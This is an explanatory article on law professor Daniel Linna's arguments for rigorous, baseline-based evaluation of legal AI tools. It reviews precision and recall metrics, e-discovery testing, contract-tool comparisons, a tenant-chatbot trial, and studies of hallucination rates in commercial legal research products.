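# Dan Linna on testing AI tools for legal work

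## Why Linna says law must first define good work

Daniel W. Linna Jr. teaches law and computer science at Northwestern University and studies how to tell whether software does legal work well. Since before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, Linna has argued that people should test AI tools for legal work openly, with sound methods, and against the human work the tools would replace. Linna starts from the claim that lawyers have never settled what good legal work is, so testers have no standard for judging a tool's output. Linna wrote about this in detail in 2020 and 2021 and returned to it in a 2026 podcast interview.

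Before he practiced law, Linna was IT manager for a group of industrial equipment companies, where he turned business processes into database code and tracked performance figures, according to Rynkiewicz's ABA Journal profile, *Dan Linna*. He then became a litigator and an equity partner at the law firm Honigman Miller Schwartz and Cohn, with General Motors among his clients, and left to teach full time at Michigan State University. He now holds a joint appointment in Northwestern's law and engineering schools. In his first appearance on the law firm Seyfarth Shaw's podcast, *Pioneers and Pathfinders* (2021), he discussed, among other topics, why he thought quality would be "the next wave in legal".

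### What the tools do

A legal research tool takes a question, such as whether a landlord may keep a tenant's deposit, and returns an answer with the cases and statutes that support it. A drafting tool produces a contract clause, a letter or a section of a brief (the written argument a lawyer files with a court). Other tools check existing work. A judge can load both sides' briefs into one and get a list of the cases each side cited and those that both perhaps should have cited. Linna described these checkers in *Professor Daniel Linna on Chatbots, Innovation Labs*, an undated interview with Smith on the website of the legal software company Everlaw.

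Many of the newer tools use generative AI, which produces new text in response to a request. It composes this text from patterns in the writing it was trained on, and a fluent answer can be wrong. A hallucination is an answer that states something false or cites a source that does not support it. The notorious legal example is a brief that cites court decisions that do not exist. Vendors try to reduce the risk with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system first fetches documents, for instance from a publisher's database of cases, and then writes its answer from them. Linna told Smith that RAG "feels a little bit more like using rules", because it narrows the material the system draws on. The system can still fetch the wrong case or misdescribe the right one.

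Linna also objects to treating generative AI as the whole of AI. He has worked with Rentervention, a chatbot for Chicago tenants. A tenant describes a problem in ordinary language, and the software sorts it into a category, then follows fixed rules to gather the facts and reach an outcome. Linna would like more tools like this, and fears that the boom in generative AI will push developers to use probabilistic systems where plain rules would work.

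To compare tools, a tester needs a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Someone has to write the answer key, and for some legal tasks that is fairly easy. For example, a choice-of-law clause states which state's or country's law governs a contract, and whether a given clause is one has a yes-or-no answer. Linna (2020) used this example in a workshop draft on "effectiveness evaluation", his term for testing whether a tool does the legal task it is meant for, and how well. No comparable answer key exists for whether the contract as a whole is good.

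Linna had run into the problem by 2018, when his post on teaching lawyers to assess AI appeared on Legal Tech Monitor. He wrote that most law students and lawyers could not explain in general terms how these technologies work, much less assess them. His new course at Northwestern would spend two full class meetings on assessment, and the students would build a framework for judging legal products. The post included a rough list of questions, mostly taken from the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt and a machine-learning textbook. Many concern data, such as where the training examples came from, how they differ from what the tool will handle in use, and whether the people who labelled them brought a bias. A data scientist can make progress on those, but needs lawyers who agree on what "right" means to answer a question near the top of the list, "Who decides whether the machine gets it right?"

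### The missing quality movement

Linna (2020) took up that question in *Evaluating Legal Services*, a book chapter. He posted the draft on 12 March 2020, and the book, Vogl's *Research Handbook on Big Data Law*, came out in 2021. He began by asking readers to compare two proposed contracts for the same commercial deal. Which is of higher quality, and how much value did drafting and negotiating each one produce? Would the answer change if software had done some of the work? Would it change again if the software served people who would otherwise have no lawyer?

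Linna argues that nobody can answer these questions well because law never went through a "quality movement". The term comes from manufacturing, where companies learned to set a standard way of doing each job, trace defects to their causes and measure the results. Medicine followed with evidence-based practice. Linna says law "muddles along", with lawyers deferring to standards they have never tested.

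The law professor William H. Simon had made the same complaint in a 2012 article, *Where Is the "Quality Movement" in Law Practice?* Linna's research assistant Mona Kalantar retold Simon's argument a few weeks before the chapter appeared, writing in *Getting Around to the Quality Movement in Law* that the quest for continuous improvement has largely bypassed legal practice. Simon's list of reforms consisted of standardized work, root-cause analysis of errors, peer review and performance measurement. Linna's list, which shows Simon's influence, has standard work, error detection, peer review, performance measurement and continuous improvement. Linna adds that data analytics and AI need good data about the work that goes in and the work that comes out, and that a profession cannot supply this data if it does not measure its work.

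Linna borrows two methods from industry, lean thinking and Six Sigma. Lean thinking grew out of Toyota's production system. Its practitioners examine each step of a job and cut the steps that add nothing for the customer. Six Sigma is a statistical discipline for reducing defects, largely by reducing the variation between one run of a process and the next. *Unlocking the Potential of AI for English Law*, Linna's undated slides for an Oxford event, gave both as examples of what law had missed. Both methods focus on how people do the work, which Linna thinks lawyers seldom examine.

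Lawyers judge quality by inputs. Firms boast of lawyers from the fanciest law schools, Linna said in the 2026 interview, and "they're the best, because we say they're the best." According to the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *Quality Metrics*, the billable hour long served as a measure of the value of legal work and even of its quality, though companies' in-house legal departments have begun to develop measures of output. An older paper, *Evaluating the Competence of Lawyers*, found that in most instances nobody had shown a link between a lawyer's training or reputation and competent performance. Even experienced corporate clients often fall back on opaque rankings and anecdotes, the law professor Noel Semple wrote in Slaw's *Measuring Legal Service Value Part 1* (2018).

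The chapter discusses measuring inputs, process and outputs instead, and summarizes several models by other people. Rebecca Sandefur and Thomas Clarke's model is for helpers who are not lawyers, and one by the legal executive Paul Lippe is for contracts. Semple (2018) offers the broadest model in *Measuring Legal Service Value*, proposing that a legal service's value depends on its effectiveness, its affordability, the client's experience of it, and its effects on other people. Semple's output metrics assess what the service achieved in the world, or the written and spoken work itself. Internal metrics assess whether a firm has processes that demonstrably support good output, and input metrics cover the attributes and credentials of the people who do the work.

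Software has no law degree and no reputation among judges. Its closest equivalent to a credential is its training data, and Linna asks how to evaluate that too. A buyer who has always judged lawyers by their credentials therefore has to look at process and output, perhaps for the first time.

Some clients already score their law firms. Kalantar describes a scorecard from the Association of Corporate Counsel with eight measures, including responsiveness, cost, and whether the client would hire the firm again. Legal Tracker, a billing product, had gathered data from more than 950 corporate law departments and 42,000 law firms. But most of this information concerns service and spending. Kalantar concluded that lawyers had more data than ever but made little use of it to judge the quality of legal work, because legal departments cannot afford to hire several firms for the same matter and compare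 their work.

According to the chapter's abstract, the absence of a quality movement is also to blame for poor access to justice, a lack of diversity and lawyers' work-life imbalance. Each of those claims would need its own evidence, but the argument about AI does not depend on them.

### Five litigators, five ways

Linna restated the case in a 4 February 2026 episode of Seyfarth's *Pioneers and Pathfinders*. He said that much legal work contains "unnecessary variance", and that five litigators in a big firm will do the same task five different ways. Anyone who looked at the evidence, he argued, would count some of that variation as error or as a cause of poor outcomes.

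This makes tools harder to build. Document automation, the simplest kind of legal software, fills in a template, so somebody first has to decide what the template says. The podcast's host, Steve Poor, a former chair of Seyfarth, remembered "a brutal argument" at the firm some twenty years earlier over where certain clauses should go in a real estate lease. The problem is less visible with machine learning, where a developer trains the system on past documents. If nobody has recorded which of the five litigators' approaches worked better, the system learns a mixture of them all, including the litigators' habits.

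Scoring suffers more. If each of the five writes the answer key for a benchmark, a tool whose draft matches one key will lose marks on the other four, and the tester cannot tell whether the draft is bad or merely departs from the marker's habits. Linna complained on the Seyfarth podcast that lawyers are "great at poking all kinds of holes" in AI output without first working out what good looks like or what evidence supports their own methods. In the September 2020 workshop draft, he had applied the argument to regulation, writing that the legal industry has no standards or methods for analyzing a claim by a regulator or a vocal group of attorneys that AI could harm consumers. He kept the argument in the published version, *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Legal Services* (2021).

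Dolin's (2018) slides on legal quality suggest a more hopeful view of the same pattern. They describe how new technology tends to displace an old legal process. Everyone assumes the old process is good. When the new one arrives, critics show that it is imperfect, and the dispute leads people to give the old one a long overdue test. On this view, lawyers' fault-finding is useful, provided somebody then examines the lawyers' work just as closely.

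Linna's argument has only partly held up. In 2020 he warned that the lack of rigor threatened progress in AI for law. Companies have since built generative AI into the main legal research products without waiting for the profession to agree on what a good brief is. But the lack of an agreed standard still makes it hard for buyers to tell which of these tools are any good.

### Whether anyone can measure a good brief

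In the 2026 interview, Poor raised the obvious objection, asking Linna how you can ever quantify quality "in a practice that's so individualized." Quality, as Poor described it, depends not only on errors such as a wrong case or bad grammar, but also on the style and presentation that make a brief good.

In reply, Linna pointed to lean thinking and Six Sigma, and said that lawyers neglect process. At Toyota, he said, a worker who spots a defect and stops the assembly line earns praise for it. When a hallucinated citation turns up in a brief, lawyers call it lazy lawyering and say that the author should have checked. Linna would rather have a process that catches the error. He added that lawyers made errors long before AI, and cited a California study in which some of the state's best firms had misspelled the names of cases and even of the judge. (The podcast's automatic transcript garbles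 the researcher's name, but Linna probably meant Itai Gurari, founder of the legal research company Judicata.) He granted that quality depends partly on the setting and on what the client wants. "It's hard to measure quality, but we're not being evidence based," he said. Most lawyers would call a choice-of-law clause important, he noted, yet researchers found that a surprising number of contracts have none.

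This answers about half of the objection. Linna shows that lawyers neglect things they could easily count, which is a fair rebuke to anyone who says legal quality can't be measured. But Poor had already set aside the category that includes misspelled names and missing clauses, and Linna doesn't say in his reply how to score the persuasiveness of an argument. His contract example is also weaker than it looks. He gave no figure and named no study, and he treats the missing clause as a defect because lawyers would call it one, which is the kind of untested professional norm he criticizes elsewhere. Some parties may leave the clause out because they can't agree on one. To meet his own standard of evidence, Linna would need to show that contracts without the clause lead to more disputes or costlier ones.

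Kalantar reports that Judicata sold a product, Clerk, that graded how well a brief was argued and drafted and compared outcomes in similar cases. Outcomes are an unreliable guide to quality, since a weak brief can win on strong facts. Lippe holds that most legal services are far more measurable than practitioners recognize, and that most attempts to measure quality will improve performance even if the measures are imperfect. Semple thinks measurement is worth the trouble but may be dangerous if done poorly. For example, if a firm scored briefs on the number of correct citations, its lawyers would soon fill briefs with them, whether or not they helped the argument. An older paper, *Measuring the Quality of Legal Services*, describes a quality assurance system for law as possible in principle but likely to remain theoretical for the foreseeable future.

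Poor's objection therefore applies to the brief as a whole but not to many of its parts. In drafts by lawyers and machines alike, a tester can already check whether a cited case exists, whether it supports the sentence that cites it, and whether a contract contains the clauses the client asked for. For the rest, Linna mostly has questions. He asks his students what a good outcome is, why it is good, and what else would indicate a high-quality brief.

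## How a legal AI tool can be measured

When lawyers can agree on the right answer, a tester can count how often a tool finds it. Most of Linna's examples of good testing come from searching documents for a lawsuit and finding clauses in contracts, two jobs where this kind of counting is possible. The measures come from information retrieval, the study of search systems.

### Counting hits and misses

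In an invented example, a company has 1,000 contract clauses, and its lawyers have established that 100 of them limit a supplier's liability. A tool flags 80 clauses, of which 72 limit liability (hits) and 8 do not (false alarms). It misses 28 relevant clauses and correctly leaves the other 892 unflagged.

| Measure | Formula | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (share of all the relevant items that the tool finds) | hits ÷ (hits + misses) | 72 ÷ 100 = 72% |
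| Precision (share of the flagged items that are relevant) | hits ÷ (hits + false alarms) | 72 ÷ 80 = 90% |
| F-measure (harmonic mean of precision and recall) | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 2 × 0.90 × 0.72 ÷ 1.62 = 80% |
| Accuracy (share of all items that the tool treats correctly) | (hits + items rightly left alone) ÷ all items | 964 ÷ 1,000 = 96.4% |

Accuracy is the highest of these figures and the least useful. A tool that flagged nothing would score 90% because it would classify the 900 irrelevant clauses correctly, but its recall would be zero. If a tool flagged everything, it would have perfect recall and a precision of 10%. The F-measure is low in both cases because it is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of precision and recall. The tool that flags everything gets an F-measure of 18%, whereas an ordinary average would give it 55%.

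The F-measure gives recall and precision equal weight, and a lawyer may not want that. Missing a liability clause could cost the client a lot of money, while a false alarm takes only a minute to read. A buyer who needs to find such clauses could sensibly choose the tool with the higher recall, even if its F-measure is lower.

### Electronic discovery, the model case

Linna's model for measuring legal AI tools is electronic discovery, the search of digital files for documents that a party must hand over in a lawsuit. Even an ordinary business dispute can involve millions of pages. Law firms used to have junior lawyers read them on paper, then moved the work to screens and to cheaper contract lawyers, but clients still wanted to pay less. Technology-assisted review (TAR), which uses software to pick out the relevant documents, offered a way to lower the bill. Lawyers were skeptical and predicted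 that courts would be slow to accept it.

In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began testing software for technology-assisted review (TAR) in the Legal Track of its Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), using recall and precision. The lawyer Maura Grossman and the computer scientist Gordon Cormack built on this research and found that certain TAR systems outperformed manual review. Linna wrote in 2020 that TAR spread faster than most lawyers had expected, in large part because of these tests and because judges endorsed it and sometimes ordered its use. Clients who saw that TAR worked also demanded the savings it offered.

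Testing a search tool requires somebody to label the documents first, and people label them differently. According to Linna, two reviewers will not agree on which documents are relevant more than 70% of the time, so nobody should expect software to match a gold standard set of human labels more often than that. A tool that reaches 68% may be doing as well as a second lawyer would. Because reviewers disagree, a test against one reviewer's labels can't distinguish an excellent tool from a good one. The 70% figure is safer to treat as an observation about past reviews than as the fixed limit Linna describes, since clearer instructions to reviewers might raise agreement.

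Linna admits that routine testing did not follow. By 2020 lawyers had guidelines for technology-assisted review (TAR) and toolkits for evaluating it, but they still did not evaluate its effectiveness as standard practice, and there was no consensus on what counted as a reasonable process or result. Grossman and Cormack's later work showed that some of the TAR methods in use were not effective. This weakens TAR as a model case, because courts and clients accepted a whole category of software after a few good studies had shown only that certain systems within it were effective.

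### Why other tasks are harder

Electronic discovery takes place in what Linna calls a closed system. The tester has the complete set of documents and a definition of relevance, and can give people and software the same set to review. This matters most for recall, the share of relevant documents found, because calculating it requires some idea of how many relevant documents there are. The tester can estimate how many the software missed by reading a random sample of the documents it rejected.

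Many other legal tasks are open-ended. A contract tool will have to handle clauses that nobody has drafted yet, and a research tool has to handle whatever a lawyer asks. The law also changes, so a test's answer key can become outdated. Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI* that a case can closely match the wording of a question and still be irrelevant because a later decision overruled it.

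Linna mentions a further complication, which is that many of these tasks have an objectively correct answer, at least in theory. Software that mislabels a choice-of-law clause has made a mistake, whereas in a disagreement over whether an email is relevant, the human reviewer may be wrong. The passing score should therefore be higher than in discovery. Linna suggested in 2021 that these differences may explain why there were so few public evaluations of legal AI outside discovery.

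### Two early tests of contract tools

In February 2018, LawGeex, a company that sold contract-review software, published a comparison of its own tool with 20 lawyers, who had to identify clauses in five nondisclosure agreements. LawGeex reported that the tool was 94% accurate and the lawyers averaged 85%.

Linna objected that LawGeex reported only accuracy and said it should also have reported recall, precision and the F-measure. As the invented example shows, a tool can have high accuracy and still miss many of the clauses that matter. He also noted that LawGeex told the lawyers to ignore what they knew about the issues and apply set definitions instead, which makes the result harder to extend to real practice. In 2020 he had been harsher, writing that nobody would hand-pick a small group of participants for a serious study. He still thought the design gave others a general framework to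 build on.

QuisLex, a legal services company, published a broader test in February 2019. It tested ten tools that extract text from contracts, retested four of them after training them on custom examples, and gave the same kind of work to an "untrained human". It also devised a scale for partly correct answers.

| QuisLex (2019) | Recall | Precision | F-measure | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
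| Ten tools as sold | 58–79% | 84–99% | 72–81% | 29–80% |
| Four tools after custom training | 35–96% | 47–100% | 41–98% | 35–97% |
| Untrained human | 65% | 99% | 78% | 79% |

Linna sees the wide range of scores as evidence that AI tools need testing. He called the methodology sound apart from the human baseline, the human performance against which the tools are compared. QuisLex said that it had used "entry-level resources" for this baseline and explained little more. The untrained human scored about as well as the tools as sold, but readers cannot judge how poor a result this is for the vendors without knowing who the human was and how they worked.

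Linna does not mention another problem, which is that the scores in the first row are inconsistent under the standard formulas. A tool with an F-measure of 72% must have an accuracy of at least about 56%, but the lowest accuracy in that row is 29%. Either QuisLex calculated accuracy in some other way or on different material, or one of the figures is wrong. A reader would need to know which explanation is correct before comparing these scores with LawGeex's 94%.

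QuisLex also did not say which tool earned which score, so no buyer could use the results to choose one. This fails one of the criteria for a good measure that Linna takes from *Ethically Aligned Design*, a 2019 report by the engineering association IEEE with a chapter on law. The criteria are:

- **Meaningful metrics:** the measure gives an accurate picture that people can readily understand.
- **Sound methods:** the testers use proper sampling and statistics.
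- **Valid data:** the test material is vetted for bias and resembles what the system will handle in use.
- **Awareness and consensus:** people widely understand the methods and accept them as evidence.
- **Implementation:** practitioners can feasibly take the measurements, and widely do.
- **Transparency:** experts and the public can scrutinize the methods and results.

The TREC tests do well on most of this list, but electronic discovery as a whole does poorly on implementation. The IEEE divided the audience for these measures into experts and non-experts, and counted lawyers and judges as non-experts. Linna would add a group between the two, "legal-expert users", who understand how a system functions and are expected to help test it.

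### Better than what?

In discovery, technology-assisted review (TAR) did not have to be perfect and only had to beat manual review. Linna applies the same standard to AI tools generally. He repeated this view to Illinois legislators on 2 November 2023, saying that "perfection is not the goal" and that AI systems must be compared with existing ones, "which have bias and other problems."

This is the right reply to people who reject a tool over any error. If lawyers miss 15% of the problem clauses and a tool misses 5%, banning the tool until it misses none leaves clients worse off. But the rule works only with the right baseline, which depends on what would happen without the tool.

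When a company already pays lawyers to review its contracts, the baseline should be those lawyers working as they normally do, which includes using what they know. LawGeex did not let lawyers do that. If a lawyer is going to check the tool's output, it is more useful to compare lawyers with the tool to lawyers without it. Even when error rates are equal, the risks may differ, because one tool may make the same mistake for every client, while five lawyers will make different mistakes. Because the profession has measured so little of its own work, a tester usually has to pay lawyers to do the task to get a baseline.

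Tenants in eviction court are in a different position because only 12% of them have a lawyer, compared with 81% of landlords, according to a report cited in The Columbia Chronicle's *Rentervention connects renters with legal services, virtually*. Most of these tenants were never going to get a good housing lawyer, so the baseline for judging a free chatbot may be getting no help at all.

That is a lower standard, but a tool can still fail to meet it. A tenant who is wrongly told that it is safe to stop paying rent may lose a home they would have kept without the advice. Koenecke and colleagues argue that members of the public usually can't tell whether a legal answer is plausible, so tools for them need to be more trustworthy than AI in most other fields. This is in tension with Linna's rule, but the two are compatible if the test counts the harm from bad answers as well as the benefit from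 good ones.

Having no help at all is also less common than it sounds. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports a British survey from December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 people in it who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 had used an AI chatbot for help with it. Only 6% used a chatbot and nothing else, according to Legal Futures' *People with legal problems turn to chatbots for emotional support*, so most chatbot users also used other sources. A new legal aid tool should probably have to do better than the help its users would otherwise find, which for some now includes ChatGPT.

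### The Rentervention trial

Linna has helped run one such comparison. *The Impact of Empathy in Conversational AI* (2024) tested a chatbot, built with help from the Chicago tenants' service Rentervention, against a page of frequently asked questions (FAQ). Sabine Brunswicker of Purdue University led the paper, and Linna and Rashidian were among its four authors.

The 277 participants came from a pool of research volunteers at Northwestern. Each read a scenario about a tenant in a dispute over a security deposit. The researchers chose a problem with a known correct solution. They randomly assigned people to a plain chatbot, an empathetic chatbot or the FAQ page. Both bots followed the same legal logic, but the empathetic one used "you" instead of "the tenant" and included phrases such as "let us think this through". Half of the participants read a version of the scenario written to make them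 angry, with capital letters and exclamation points, which made six groups of about 46 people. Everyone then took a quiz on the legal rules and rated the help they had received.

The clearest result was that people who used either bot reported much less mental effort than people who read the FAQ page, with average scores of about 8 against 11. Which format people trusted most depended on their mood. Among participants who had read the calm scenario, the empathetic bot scored 17.6 for trustworthiness, the FAQ page 16.3 and the plain bot 15.6. Among the angry participants, the FAQ page scored 16.8, the plain bot 15.7 and the empathetic bot 15.2. The paper also concludes that empathetic language made the bot seem more helpful, but the evidence is weak, because the difference was about one point and was statistically significant in only some of the analyses.

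The paper's text also says that the empathetic bot went to the groups that one of its tables lists under the plain bot, and it swaps the angry and calm groups too. This may be a writing error. If the data have the same error, the findings on empathy and anger would be unreliable, but the comparison between the bots and the FAQ page would still hold, because the text and the table agree on which groups read the FAQs.

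In his 2023 testimony, Linna said that the trial evaluated the chatbot's accuracy and its use of empathetic language. The published paper reports no accuracy results. The researchers had quiz scores that could have shown whether people learned more from a bot than from the FAQ page, but they used them only as a control variable. So the trial tested how the help felt to people but did not establish whether it worked, which is what Linna means by effectiveness. *Trust through words*, a 2025 article by the same four researchers, also covers language and trust.

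Ratings are a poor substitute for that missing result. *Mind the Style* (2026) describes an experiment outside law with two chatbots that differed only in style. The friendlier one left users more satisfied but raised the task completion rate only among women. Linna told Smith that he wanted more studies like the Rentervention trial, partly to help people understand when to trust a chatbot. To study that, researchers would need to include some wrong answers and see whether users' trust fell.

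### Scoring free text

The bots in the trial followed rules, so the researchers knew the right path through them in advance. A generative AI tool composes a new answer each time, and Linna's detailed proposals date from before lawyers had such tools. *A rapid evidence review of evaluation techniques for large language models* (Kelsall, Tan and colleagues, 2025) covers 140 papers on language models in law. Among systems that answer legal questions, the most common task was to write a long answer. The reviewers found that researchers sometimes scored generated text by accuracy, a measure the reviewers consider unfit for the purpose. Unlike a clause label, which is right or wrong, a memo can state the law correctly but cite one bad case and omit an exception.

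*Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes between decisions and generated text. Traditional measures still work when a model classifies documents or chooses from a list. For generated text, a tester can compare the output with a reference answer, use human assessors, or have a language model grade it, as the Chinese legal AI competition CAIL-2024 did for legal consultations.

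All three methods share problems with the older tests. A reference answer reflects the habits of whoever wrote it. Human assessors disagree, and Koenecke and colleagues note that experts contest even narrower judgments, such as which precedent controls a case. Using a model to mark answers is cheap, but somebody has to check its marks against those of lawyers. Experience with discovery suggests having two lawyers mark the same answers as well, because a model's 70% agreement with one lawyer is poor only if a second lawyer would agree with the first more often.

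Testers can also break a memo into countable parts. Suppose a panel of lawyers lists ten cases that a good answer should cite, and a tool cites eight cases, six of which are on the list. The tool's recall is 60% and its precision is 75%, if the panel's list is complete. The tester still has to check each citation. Stanford researchers and the testing company Vals AI have since graded written answers from commercial legal tools.

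Kelsall and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Luo and colleagues asked language models whether online posts met any of 11 definitions of hate speech. The models, especially GPT-4, sorted the posts well, but when they also had to explain their verdicts, they performed worse and hallucinated more. Those models are now old, and Luo and colleagues thought their simple prompts might have caused the problem. Even so, a tester can't assume that a tool with the right verdict has given the right reasons.

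Linna insists on comparing tools against a baseline, and this also works for free-text answers with little change. A tester can give lawyers and a tool the same question, then have other lawyers mark the answers without knowing where they came from. Randomized trials also work for free text, because they can measure what people do with an answer. A trial of a generative housing chatbot could count how many tenants afterwards knew the landlord's deadline for returning their deposit, and how many sent the landlord a letter that got the law right.

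## What error-rate studies found and how Linna responds

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which have long dominated legal research in the United States, launched generative AI research tools between October 2023 and January 2024. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Neither company had published evidence for these claims when Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested them in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025).

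### The Stanford-led study

The researchers, most of them at Stanford, released a first version of the study in 2024 and published the final version in a law journal in 2025. They asked each tool 202 questions. They had filed the list with a public registry beforehand, so they could not choose questions based on how the tools performed.

Of the 202 questions, 80 were general research questions, some of them from practice tests for the bar exam. Seventy depended on place or time, such as a point on which federal appeals courts disagree. Thirty asked for plain facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a mistake to test whether the tool would correct it. One of these asked for a case showing that a pedestrian who blocks the sunlight from someone's solar panels can face a theft charge.

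Graders checked whether each answer was correct and whether its sources supported it. Suppose a tool says that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage. If it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right, the answer is accurate. If it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning, the answer is still true but counts as a hallucination because the source doesn't support it. An answer with no citation counts as incomplete, as does a refusal to answer. A fourth person graded 48 of the answers without seeing the first three graders' marks and agreed with them 85% of the time, well above the 70% agreement rate that Linna gives for reviewers in electronic discovery.

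| Tool (tested March to May 2024) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 19% | 62% | at least 17% |

The last column makes Ask Practical Law AI look better than it should, because the tool avoided many errors by not answering. If incomplete answers are excluded, the hallucination rate rises to about 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw's tool and nearly half for Ask Practical Law AI. Over the full set of questions, all three hallucinated less than GPT-4, then a leading general model, which had to answer without looking anything up.

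Westlaw's tool also wrote longer answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a single false statement made an answer count as a hallucination. By a rough calculation, the difference in length explains a little under half of the gap between the two tools' hallucination rates. At Lexis+ AI's error rate per word, about 31% of 350-word answers would count as hallucinations, compared with 44% for Westlaw's tool.

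Many of the errors were hard to spot. Lexis+ AI presented a rule from one California case as good law while citing the later case that had overruled it. Westlaw's tool described the Nebraska Supreme Court as reversing the US Supreme Court on federal law, which a state court cannot do. The cases in both answers were real, so a lawyer who only checked that they existed would have found nothing wrong.

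Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions and do not present their figures as error rates for everyday legal research. They wanted to know whether RAG had solved hallucination, and an error rate of 17% is enough to show that it had not. But they compared the tools only with GPT-4, not with lawyers answering the same questions, so nobody can say whether lawyers would have made fewer errors.

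### The wrong product

The first version of the study compared LexisNexis's general research tool with Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI, which draws on the company's how-to guides and templates. It left out Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, Thomson Reuters's general research tool. The legal technology blog LawSites reported the complaints that followed. To illustrate a hallucination, the researchers had shown Ask Practical Law AI's answer to a trial question, not one of the study's 202 questions, about why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*. The tool had failed to point out that she hadn't dissented. Greg Lambert of the law firm Jackson Walker asked Westlaw's tool the same question, and it answered correctly.

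Daniel Ho, one of the study's authors, replied that Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw product. The company said the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for something it was not meant to do, and then gave them access to the Westlaw product. The researchers reran their questions in late May 2024. When the new version of the study came out, LawSites reported that Westlaw's tool was more accurate than Ask Practical Law AI but hallucinated at nearly twice the rate of Lexis+ AI.

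LexisNexis objected too. Its chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, said that the researchers had never contacted the company, that it had released an improved version in late April, after the tests, and that its own analysis showed a much lower hallucination rate, though he gave no figure. He also said that "hallucination-free" applied to linked citations, meaning that the user can click through to the document. The answer that stated a rule and cited the case that had overruled it would meet that standard, but a lawyer who reads "100% hallucination-free" in an advertisement probably expects more.

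### Lawyers as the baseline

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, included lawyers in its tests and asked the vendors for permission first. Its February 2025 study collected questions from ten leading US and British law firms and covered seven tasks, including summarizing documents and redlining (marking changes to a contract), according to Legal IT Insider's *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores in first major industry GenAI benchmarking*. An automated system compared the answers with reference answers, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025).

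The tools did best at answering questions about a document, where Harvey, a legal AI assistant, scored 94.8%. Harvey scored 80.2% at putting events in order, the same as the lawyers, according to Intellek's *Legal AI in 2025*. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reported that CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' assistant, beat the lawyers in all four tasks the company entered it for. But Rayan Krishnan, who co-founded Vals AI, said he would not want his own lawyer to use such a tool for redlining "out of the box".

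The October 2025 edition of Vals AI's *VLAIR* added legal research. Six named law firms were among those that helped write 200 questions with reference answers. Vals AI gave the questions to three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), to ChatGPT, and to lawyers from one US firm, who had two weeks and could use anything except generative AI. This time people marked the answers, with at least two lawyers or law librarians scoring each one without knowing where it came from. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, source quality for 40%, and presentation for 10%.

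All four AI products scored higher overall than the lawyers, at 74% to 78% against 69%. For accuracy alone, Vals AI gave the specialist tools 78% to 81% and ChatGPT 80%. The lawyers averaged 71%, according to Legal Tech Monitor. ChatGPT scored 70% on sources, below the specialist tools' average of 76%. Scores fell by an average of 14 points on questions that involved the law of more than one jurisdiction.

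Vals AI's graders gave partial credit, so an accuracy score of 80% doesn't mean that 20% of the answers contained a hallucination. Vals AI thinks the lawyers lost marks for writing short answers that left out parts of the reference answer, and the lawyers had fewer scores of zero than the tools. Extra sentences could earn marks in this study, but in the Stanford-led study they gave a tool more chances to fail. A wordy tool could therefore do well in the first and badly in the second with research of the same quality.

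Vals AI also says that the AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that where the lawyers did better, their margin was 9 points. Those figures would put the products more than 20 points ahead overall, but their actual lead was between 5 and 9 points. Until Vals AI explains how it calculated the 31 points, the overall scores are safer to quote.

The biggest weakness of these results is that major vendors are missing from them. LexisNexis withdrew Lexis+ AI from the February results, saying a product upgrade had made its results out of date. In October, neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters took part. A third large research company, vLex, agreed to take part but pulled out before publication, saying the benchmark was not designed for enterprise AI tools. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025)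 reported that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public. If vendors with poor scores are the most likely to withdraw, the published averages will be too high. Vals AI also disclosed that one or more participants were its customers.

The 17% and 33% error rates date from the spring of 2024, and neither study gives a rate for the tools that most American lawyers would now buy. LexisNexis released its Protégé assistant in January 2025 and Thomson Reuters released CoCounsel Legal that August. *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?*, published by LLRX in April 2026, pointed out that the Stanford-led study covers neither. Thomson Reuters has since built a benchmark called CoCoBench. Alexander (2026) presented it on the company's behalf in *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard*, and argued that bar exam questions and single prompts were never designed for the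 way legal work happens. This is a fair criticism of both studies, though it comes from a company evaluating its own product.

### What Linna says about the studies

Linna commented briefly on this research in his February 2026 interview on the Seyfarth podcast. He mentioned "a couple studies that came out of Stanford" and said there were "some reasonable criticisms" of them, but did not specify the criticisms. He added that people also learn a lot from how the systems work and where they might make errors. He did not discuss Vals AI.

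Other critics were right that the Stanford tests first used the wrong product, and the rerun dealt with this. Legal IT Insider said the tests had a reputation for being contrived to trick the AI into failure. That is mostly unfair, since only 22 of the 202 questions contained a false premise and the tools were most accurate on those. Vals AI's Krishnan thought it important to get the vendors' permission and full access to their products, which helps a tester use a product properly but also lets the vendor refuse. The most serious criticism, by the standard Linna has set out elsewhere, is that the tests had no human baseline, though he didn't raise this in the interview.

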